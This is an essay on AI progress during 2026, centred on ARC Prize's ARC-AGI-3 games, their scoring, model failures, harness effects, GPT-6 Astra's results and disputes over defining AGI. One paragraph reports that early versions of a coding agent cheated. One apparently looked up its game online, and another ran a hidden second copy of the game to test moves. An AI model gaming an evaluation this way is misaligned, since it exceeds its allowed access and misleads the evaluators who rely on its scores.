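The organisers' claim about knowledge holds up better than the claim that models can't reason, because the organisers would expect models to succeed in mathematics. But they also wrote in January 2026 that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to paradigm-shifting innovation belonged to "the realm of science fiction", and that judgement has held up poorly. Ten months later, models had produced such innovation, at least in mathematics, though the proofs don't show that they did so efficiently.

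Much less is known about long reasoning without a checker. With Lean, a model that finds a valid proof once in 50 attempts is very useful, because Lean can identify that proof. If the question is whether two companies should merge, 256 attempts may give 256 plausible arguments, and an early mistake in any of them can go unnoticed to the end. Developers also have no simple reward for training models on such questions. GPT-5 kept a running total through 2,176 additions without an outside check, but each step was easy and required no judgement.

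## 2026: games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, on 25 March 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. By contrast, a model that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis has the goal and the rules for valid steps from the start.

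Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the player crosses a maze while disarming turrets. In another, "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier moves, and the player needs ghosts to hold switches open.

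The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities the games test: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. In the ghost game, a player explores by trying the rewind control and builds a model by working out that ghosts repeat old moves. Goal-setting means realising that the switches matter, and planning means timing each run so a ghost is on the right switch when the player needs it. The earlier ARC puzzles mostly tested modelling, because the examples came with the puzzle and the goal was always to draw the missing grid.

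Like those puzzles, the games rely only on core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can block each other. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models, and 55 are fully private and used for the annual contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently. The organisers made them so because they believed that models had trained on material too similar to the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 2. A model's score on the public games is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on the hidden ones.

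### Counting moves

Chollet's formula for intelligence divides skill by prior knowledge and experience, but scores on the earlier ARC tests measured only skill. The new score also takes account of experience, by counting the moves a player needs. Reasoning and running code are free. For each completed level, the score is

S = min((h/a)², 1.15)

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the human baseline. To set the baseline, ARC Prize has members of the public play the game for the first time and ranks those who complete the level by how few actions they took. The baseline is the middle player's total, or the slower of the middle two.

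Suppose four testers complete a level in 18, 22, 30 and 41 actions. The baseline is 30, and an AI would score as follows:

| Actions the AI takes | (h/a)² | Level score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 1.44 | 115% (the maximum) |
| 30 | 1 | 100% |
| 60 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 150 | 0.04 | 4% |

Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 6 for the sixth, for a total of 21. An AI that completes only the first three levels can score at most 6/21, or 29 per cent, however efficient it is. The final score is the average over all the games.

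At launch, the baseline was the second-fastest tester's action count, and no level could score above 100 per cent. ARC Prize Foundation found that a lucky early choice could decide who came second, and that one weak level could drag down the score for an otherwise excellent game, so it changed both rules on 14 April. In the example, the old baseline would have been 22 actions, and an AI that took 60 would have scored 13 per cent instead of 25. Across the whole test, the change raised scores by only about half a point.

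When ARC Prize announced the games, it claimed that humans score 100 per cent. The forum user momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls this "basically p-hacking", meaning that the organisers chose a measure that guaranteed the result. The criticism of the human figure is fair, because a game qualifies if at least two of about ten testers finish it, and the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed it. In the Foundation's data on the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten testers finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. People had likewise mistaken a pooled result on ARC-AGI-2 for a typical person's score.

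The measure also penalises slow players heavily, as momom2 argues, because a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline loses three quarters of the score. Official tests stop a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect of this limit negligible, since finishing later would earn less than 4 per cent for that level. But a model stopped this way also cannot attempt the later levels, which have more weight.

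### Why the leading models scored below 1 per cent

In the first results on the semi-private games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4 per cent, GPT-5.4 0.2 per cent and Grok 4.20 0.1 per cent. The models' only instructions were that they were playing a game and should win. A much simpler program had scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games in a 2025 preview contest by learning which actions change the picture and then trying many of them. The scores aren't directly comparable because the program and the language models played different games.

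ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of two newer models playing the public games. The models had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent on the semi-private games. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings. The analysis found three common failures.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container and then dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus 4.7 had noticed by its fourth step that one action turned the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never put the two together, and it scored zero.

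The models also confused the games with ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to destroy bricks. It built a full theory of the game from a chance resemblance and used up its moves testing it. These mistakes fit the ARC organisers' view that models reason well only about subjects they already know.

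In the third kind of failure, a model completed a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, even though it wrongly believed that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to name the right idea but less likely to commit to it. In a game based on reflection, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The comparison is a little uneven because GPT-5.5's official runs did not include its reasoning. ARC Prize had to use separate runs in which it asked the model to explain itself more fully.

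### Writing the rules as a program

A model with a wrong theory needs a way to discover the error without wasting moves. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had a coding agent write its theory as a Python program. The program is a world model, meaning it predicts how the game will respond to each action.

Suppose a game shows a white square, a grey bar and a yellow dot in a room of 10 by 10 cells. The agent presses a key and the square moves one cell to the right, so the agent writes that rule into a program that predicts the next grid. When the square reaches the grey bar and stops, the program's prediction is wrong, and the agent adds a rule that grey blocks movement. Later the square passes over the yellow dot and the bar disappears, so the agent adds another rule. After each change, the agent runs a checker that replays every recorded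 move through the program and compares the predicted grids with the real ones.

Once the program fits the record, the agent can use it to search for a route to the goal. The square can only be in one of 100 cells, and the bar is either there or gone, so the search has at most 200 situations to consider, even though twelve moves in four directions make nearly 17 million possible sequences. The search finishes almost instantly and uses no moves in the real game. A separate program then carries out the plan step by step and stops as soon as the real grid differs from the predicted one.

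Many different programs will fit a record of a few dozen moves. Simpler programs are more likely to work on the next level, so Rodionov's software also repeatedly prompted the agent to replace special cases with general rules.

This combines two of the remedies that Kim and Kim recommended in 2024. The program is explicit and a computer can run it exactly, as in neuro-symbolic methods. The agent compares whole sequences of moves before making any, as in model-based reinforcement learning, but no training takes place during the game.

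The agent finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12 per cent with GPT-5.5, compared with eight games and 41.29 per cent with GPT-5.4. It could take up to 1,500 actions on a level. When Fox and colleagues rescored its released runs with a limit of 500 actions per game, the GPT-5.5 score fell to 45.1 per cent. The results were also erratic, with GPT-5.4 scoring 100 per cent on one game where GPT-5.5 scored 57.8. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes committed too early to a wrong program and kept refining it, which resembles what Opus 4.7 did without a program.

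Early versions of the agent sometimes cheated. One appears to have identified its game and downloaded material about it, and another seems to have started a second copy of the game to try out moves that wouldn't count. Rodionov threw out the results from the vulnerable versions, cut off general internet access and removed every mention of ARC.

### Was the program necessary?

A high score for the whole system doesn't show which parts of it helped. In a July study, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions, each of which added a requirement to the one before:

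| Version | What the agent had to do |
| --- | --- |
| Text | Keep a written description of the game |
| Program | Also keep the rules as a program |
| Simplification | Also simplify the program at intervals |
| Verification | Also reproduce every recorded grid exactly, using checking programs that Rodionov supplied |

Rodionov tested each version on the public games with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort. The verification version scored highest in all four conditions, though sometimes narrowly, and used far more computing. Simplification helped in three of the four. Requiring a program did not reliably help, since GPT-5.5 did better with a written description at both levels of effort. A stronger model or more reasoning raised every version's score, often by more than the difference between versions.

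In follow-up tests with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the verification version completed every level of every public game. The text version did the same at the highest level of effort, using 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. So by July 2026 a strong enough model could complete these games without being told to write a world model. It may still have needed code, because all four versions could write and run small programs at any time.

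These results apply only to the public games, which were already online when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. Public scores are also easy to inflate in other ways. The Foundation published a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human players' moves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a system that also writes and tests programs. Its score of 99 per cent came partly from using a second model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and keeping the better result.

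### What the standard test threw away

On 29 July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offered another explanation for the low official scores. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games and 13.3 per cent on the public ones. OpenAI attributed much of the poor performance to the harness, the software through which ARC Prize ran the model.

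This harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its recent moves and the brief notes in its replies, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A 64 by 64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see no more than about 42 past grids.

OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model kept its reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record grew too long, the software summarised it instead of deleting the beginning. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester had scored 48 per cent.

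OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but it compared the same model on the same games, and the two settings contain no advice about how to play. So the low scores of early 2026 partly measured forgetting. But forgetting doesn't explain all three failures in the replays. Opus 4.7 carried a theory from the first level to the second when it kept clicking on targets, but the theory was wrong.

A summary can also lose a detail that seems unimportant until several levels later. Fox and colleagues avoided this by having their software save every grid, action and result in a log. The model can search the log with code, for example to find every move after which the score changed. On the public games, adding the log to coding agents raised the scores of three models by 15.7 to 21 percentage points. The agents could already write notes to themselves without the log, so the gain came from the complete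 record. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the system scored 97.4 per cent, counting the better of two runs for each game.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on non-public games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores on the semi-private set. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In OpenAI's own harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses long records.

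| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with OpenAI's harness but mattered a lot with the standard one, although Astra oddly did better there with no reasoning than with a little. The cost fell steadily with each higher reasoning setting in OpenAI's harness, but not in the standard one.

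At the maximum setting in OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI even after models learned to finish the games. Instead, it found that once leading models have figured out how a game works, they play about as efficiently as people.

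Astra's notes help explain this. Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where things were, what the controls did and what it planned to do next. In a game about moving parts of adjustable length, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of the parts. Kim and Kim had objected that a language designed in advance limits what a program can express. Astra made up its language after seeing the game, although ARC Prize describes it as a shorthand rather than a full programming language.

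ARC Prize also ran Astra with Fox and colleagues' log and a place to run code. In the maze game, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for guards on patrol. Another program compared its predictions with what happened.

People are still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished. That comes to about $35 per finished game if they finish 42 per cent of their games, as on the public set. Astra's best result cost about $342 per game. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it counts moves and, like Chollet's formula, leaves out computation.

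A hidden game is new to the model but may be of a familiar type. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could generate large numbers of similar games and train a model on them. The same doubt applied to AdA, which had trained on generated tasks. The Foundation designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones, which makes training on similar games harder but not impossible.

### The contest results of December 2026

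The annual contest tests something different, because entries have to run offline on limited hardware. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, four teams passed 85 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which no team had done in the two previous contests. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25 per cent, up from the previous year's winning score of 24 per cent. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 per cent, but no one claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

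Faisal also gives new ARC-AGI-3 results for commercial models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top entries, which uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Chinese language model with 176 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the model would take up about 352 gigabytes, so Frieder removed parts of it and stored many of the remaining weights in three bits each.

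For the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, several agents work separately, each writing and testing programs that turn the example inputs into the outputs. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. For the games, an agent makes a few moves at a time to test an idea. It keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any scripts it might reuse. When the record of the game becomes too long for the model to read at once, the agent can start again from these files.

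The files address two of the failures in the replays. GPT-5.5 returned to ideas it had ruled out, which an agent is less likely to do if it keeps a list of them. Opus 4.7 kept a false rule, and testing rules with short experiments makes that mistake less likely.

Frieder's best entries scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. These figures come from the leaderboard that competitors see during the contest, so they can't be compared exactly with the final results. Frieder attributes the scores to the combined effect of many design and training choices.

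The system never trains its weights on the games it is tested on. This is a large change from 2024 and 2025, when the contest winners relied on test-time training. Frieder's much larger model adapts to entire games through what it reads and writes. Training beforehand still mattered, since one of Frieder's selected entries in each contest used weights tuned by reinforcement learning.

### Does memory from outside count?

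GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3 or 100 per cent depending on the software around it, so anyone measuring how well it adapts has to decide whether to count that software as part of the system.

The Foundation initially excluded specialised harnesses from its official leaderboard. It argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that a harness can contain so much human advice that the score reflects the designers' intelligence. In 2019, Chollet had made the same complaint about Deep Blue. The Foundation also pointed out that human testers get no briefing or tools, and it expects a future AGI to cope with new tasks without special help.

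Its main evidence was an experiment with an early harness from Fox's group at Duke University. The group developed its harnesses on three public games, and the Foundation then tested them on the other public games. On one of these, Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with the Duke harness. On another, it scored 0 per cent both times. The Foundation concluded that success on games the designers had seen does not carry over to games they hadn't.

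That conclusion doesn't follow from those two results, because the designers had seen neither game, and the harness worked on one but not the other. The game it failed on also seems much harder, since only two of 14 people finished it, compared with six of 12 for the other. The experiment shows that a harness doesn't guarantee success, and that the model could solve at least one game in which its official score was zero.

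OpenAI argues that its models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, and that people use them with that reasoning intact. A test that deletes it after every move measures the models under conditions in which hardly anyone would use them. Human testers could remember their thoughts between moves.

The slot-machine network in RL² is a useful comparison because it kept what it learned about each game in its hidden state. If an experimenter had cleared that state after every pull, the network could never have found the better machine, but nobody would have concluded that it was unable to learn.

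The Foundation can reply that a language model can still keep notes in the standard harness, and that choosing what to write is part of adapting. A shared, simple interface also lets people compare models from different companies. Anyone can read the notes, but only OpenAI can read the reasoning that its own harness preserves. Since September, ARC Prize has reported both kinds of result under separate labels.

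OpenAI's settings preserve reasoning that the model wrote while playing, and Fox and colleagues' log records only what happened in the game. Neither gives the model any information about the rules, so the model works out for itself whatever it learns from them. This kind of memory should count as part of the system, as a person's memory does.

In Chollet's formula, instructions on how to approach the games are prior knowledge that a person supplied, and they should reduce the credit a system gets for adapting. The version of Rodionov's first agent that Fox and colleagues tested had a prompt of around 600 lines, with directions for building and updating a simulator. Fox and colleagues' own prompt is about 30 lines long. The ability to run code is harder to classify. It contains no advice, but ARC Prize's testers had no computer to search for routes for them.

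The standard score is still useful because it measures how well a model can summarise its own experience for later use. But a low score is weak evidence that a model can't adapt, since the cause may be poor notes.

Memory also can't explain most of the progress during 2026. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the easier public games while keeping its reasoning. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the harder semi-private games in the standard harness, which discards the model's reasoning.

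In all of these tests, the agents adapt only within a single game. Rodionov's agents and Fox and colleagues' agents begin each new ARC-AGI-3 game with an empty record, so they can't improve with practice as a person might over a 90-minute session. Fox and colleagues also tried keeping the log across games in NetHack, an old computer game in which the player explores a dungeon and death is permanent. Each agent played five times in a row and could search the record of its earlier deaths. With the log, agents scored up to 2.2 times as high as the same agents without it. However, the dungeon was the same every time, so some of the improvement may have come from remembering where things were.

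## September to December 2026: whether general intelligence has been reached

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games came out the same day. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

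Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells OpenAI many of the chips it trains on, was less cautious. On 6 September he posted "AGI has arrived." Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Huang had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March, as reported in Fortune's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026), so Astra can't have been what first convinced him.

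Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) takes these remarks as a sign that the term is now mostly marketing. The word used to matter in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft but no longer does, so OpenAI can use it more freely.

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a comparison of Astra with earlier proposals for testing general intelligence. The paper points out that neither executive named a definition or a test, and that researchers have never agreed on one. The proposals include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and Nilsson's employment test, which asks whether machines can do people's jobs. For some proposals, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models, and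 others covered abilities that nobody had tested in Astra.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that solving the games would not prove AGI. After Astra solved them, ARC Prize called the model a "step-function change" but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop added that the evidence was not there yet, according to The Next Web (2026).

### Four definitions

| Whose definition | What an AGI must do | What is known about Astra |
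| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, formerly | All economically valuable work, at least as well as people | 72.6% on a test of computer use, 41.4% on AutomationBench |
| ARC Prize | Acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | Fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of game levels |
| Google DeepMind, "competent" level | Beat half of skilled people at a wide range of non-physical tasks | No published rating; DeepMind put earlier models one level lower |
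| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities | No published score |

Fortune (2026) gives OpenAI's former definition, and Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives DeepMind's. Astra does not meet OpenAI's former definition, because it still fails many office tasks and has no body to do physical work such as fixing a roof. Its results on the games fit ARC Prize's definition well, but the games cover only a small sample of what "any skill" includes.

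The last and most detailed definition comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Marcus and Bengio. It is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on how people's test scores correlate. The definition covers ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
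| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the project still listed only these two models. A rating for Astra would have been useful in September.

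ARC Prize and Hendrycks and colleagues could disagree completely about some systems. A machine that started with no knowledge but learned every skill as fast as a person would satisfy ARC Prize. Hendrycks and colleagues, if they tested it before it had learned anything, would deduct nearly all of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics. They also give adaptation only one point out of 100, so a system could score highly without it. Their example of adaptation is the Wisconsin card-sorting test, in which the player is told "right" or "wrong" and has to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number. GPT-5 got zero for adaptation. Astra would probably do better, because the ARC games require the same kind of inference at much greater length.

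Adding up the scores also hides serious weaknesses. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and recommend reporting the full profile of scores. A geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because one of its ten scores is zero.

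A single score makes more sense for people, since those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists mean this correlation when they speak of general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have largely ignored this definition. GPT-5's profile shows that a machine's strength in mathematics implies very little about its memory.

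### Learning that lasts

Lasting memory is important under both definitions. Many human skills take months to learn, so a machine that forgets everything overnight could not learn them as efficiently as a human.

Language models get around the problem by reading long records or searching stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and fails when a task involves weeks of accumulated material. They suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, perhaps using LoRA. Test-time training already adjusts weights, but the ARC systems that use it generally discard the changes after each puzzle.

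In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that what matters is whether a system learns from its user and adapts, and he treats the mechanism as a detail. He says that letting models write notes in a scratchpad has gone "unreasonably far". There is some evidence for this. The agents that Fox and colleagues tested on NetHack did better when they could search a log of their earlier games, though some of the gain may have come from remembering the map.

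Notes work well for facts, such as which client wants invoices on Mondays, but they are probably much worse for skills that people can't put into words. A radiologist who has examined 50,000 scans could not write down everything she has learned to notice, so a beginner with her notes would not see what she sees. Practice turns her System 2 judgements into System 1 ones, whereas a model with fixed weights has to read and apply its notes every time.

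Written instructions can also hurt a model's performance. Brockman says that OpenAI's staff painstakingly wrote guides to show models how the company does things, and that a number of these now make Astra perform worse, because it finds better methods by itself.

A fair test would give a model the same job for six months, then compare it with a fresh copy given only the first model's notes. If the two did equally well, the notes would contain everything the first had learned. The test would also need a human trainee for comparison, since the two copies could do equally well because neither had learned much.

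### Learning from little data

DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. A child hears about 100 million words by age 13, so the model had roughly 100,000 times as much language to learn from.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has pointed out that this comparison leaves out what children see. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes per second, for a total of about 115 trillion bytes. DeepSeek's text comes to about 59 trillion bytes, at four bytes per token. But much of what children see is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to talk and reason.

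Astra needed about half as many actions as people did on the games, which suggests that a model can learn a new task from little experience after its general training. One can ask whether that training should count against Astra, just as one could ask whether people's earlier experience should count against them in Frostbite.

Chollet's formula counts the training, whether as prior knowledge or experience, but only the part relevant to the task. Nobody can say how much of the internet is relevant to a game about rotating paint pots. ARC Prize's shorter definition is easier for Astra to meet because it covers only how efficiently a system acquires a new skill.

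People still use far less energy than Astra. ARC Prize estimates that a tester's brain uses about 0.07 cents' worth of electricity per game attempted, while Astra costs several hundred dollars per game, around 500,000 times as much. Astra's price also covers hardware and other costs, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but those costs alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Tasks without a clear goal

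Each ARC game has a goal that the player isn't told, and the program signals when the player reaches it. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games follow fixed rules and do not represent the "complexity and open-endedness of the real world". For example, someone asked to make a town library more useful has to decide what "useful" means, and may wait a year to find out whether longer opening hours helped.

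Before Astra's release, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that enthusiasts confuse high test scores with real-world flexibility, which had always been central to the idea of AGI. Astra's results on practical work give this some support. The AGI Society lists Astra's scores as 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, far below its score on the games.

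Those scores are weaker evidence than they look. They come without human scores for comparison, and such comparisons made a large difference on the ARC puzzles. Tests of this kind also usually tell the model what to do, so a model may fail because it makes a mistake while doing the work. The ability to choose sensible goals remains largely unmeasured, partly because a test needs an agreed way to mark the answers.

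### Invention and research judgement

ARC Prize states on its website that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery". It is considering how its next generation of tests, which would include ARC-AGI-4, could measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps build a better AI.

The website's claim is hard to defend after the autumn's results on 3-SAT and the Riemann hypothesis. In September, OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said that an unreleased model produced the proof and that Astra formalised and verified it. The AGI Society wrote on 10 September that the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. It also noted that a stronger model than Astra had produced the proof, so it is evidence about OpenAI's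 technology in general more than about Astra.

People had already asked all of these questions, though, and a proof either works or doesn't. Inventors also have to choose a question worth asking. Brockman's story about OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, illustrates the difference. With a month left before a deadline, the engineers let a model keep optimising the design without stopping to study its changes. When they reviewed the changes afterwards, they found a number of improvements that were on their own list but that they would never have had time to make. The model's work was valuable, but the engineers had already thought of those improvements.

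Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested research judgement more directly in *TASTE*. They gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

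With 92 pairs, a score of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points, so the best model may have been barely better than chance. The newer models aren't necessarily worse. The gap between 60 and 77 is harder to explain by chance. Still, the test measures agreement with experts, who disagree with each other on many pairs. A better measure would be which projects succeeded, but that takes years to find out.

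Mathematical ability and research judgement thus seem to have developed very unevenly. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and no program can determine which of two research proposals deserves funding.

### What forecasters expect

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. Earlier in the year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. That reasoning is strongest for the parts of AI research where results can be checked quickly and reliably, as in mathematics, such as making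 a program run faster. The *TASTE* results are a reason to doubt that it holds for the rest.

Two weeks later, in a debate hosted by Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. He gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil had argued earlier that AI lacked several abilities ordinary jobs require and that developing them would take far more computing power. The two men disagree less than their dates suggest, because an AI could match the best experts years before it had taken over all human work.

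LeCun has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they become, because text leaves out most of what people learn by watching and acting. He left Meta to build systems around learned world models. Astra's performance on the games weakens his argument somewhat, since it built a usable account of each game's rules as it played. But each game is a grid of coloured cells that changes only after the player moves, which is much simpler than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

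Chollet reviewed ARC Prize's statement on Astra before publication. The statement gives no date for AGI.

### Refining the test or moving the goal?

Forrester, a research and consulting firm, accepts that AGI has arrived and accuses the critics of changing the standard for it. It points out that Marcus helped write a definition of AGI but used a different standard when he answered Huang. That standard is a list of ten tasks on which Marcus has a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The two would count success on eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks require something closer to superintelligence.

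That may be true of the tasks, but Marcus did not invent them in response to Astra. He and Brundage published them at the end of 2024, almost a year before the definition.

ARC Prize is more open to the charge. Its 2024 launch post, written when the best score was 34 per cent, called ARC-AGI "the only AI eval which measures general intelligence". If ARC-AGI measured general intelligence when machines did badly, it is fair to ask why it stopped when they did well. ARC Prize can answer that the same post already called for AI that can "discover and invent alongside humans". It can also answer that, before anyone solved ARC-AGI-3, it said a high score would not be proof of general intelligence.

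Failing a test can be good evidence that a system isn't general, even if passing is much weaker evidence that it is. Suppose that 20 of 100 systems are general and always pass a test, while a quarter of the other 80 pass by some narrower method. Forty systems will pass, half of them general. In this example, failing shows that a system isn't general, while passing raises the probability that it is from 20 to 50 per cent. Someone who cited GPT-4o's failures on ARC as evidence against AGI can therefore consistently deny that Astra's success proves it, but can't consistently treat that success as no evidence.

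New requirements are easier to defend if their proponents stated them before a machine passed the old test and if ordinary people meet them. Lasting learning meets both conditions, since Voss and Jovanović called for it in 2023 and everyone who learns a trade does it. Efficient learning has been part of Chollet's definition since 2019.

Some newer proposals are worse. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) describes a missing stage between narrow and general AI, in which a system would need no settings chosen by people, such as a learning rate or a number of layers. Kriuk objects that a large transformer remains a transformer even when a decision tree, a much simpler kind of model, would suit the problem better. But a coding agent can write and train a decision tree when it needs one. The requirement is useful for measuring how much of the adapting a system's developers do, which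 was also Chollet's concern about Deep Blue, but a system could fail it and still be able to learn anything a person can.

Invention is a harder case. ARC Prize asked for it early, but most people never make a discovery that changes a science, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately compare AI with one well-educated person rather than with the combined talents of all well-educated people. ARC Prize could meet this objection by testing smaller inventions, such as improvising a tool for an unfamiliar job, and could give the same tests to members of the public.
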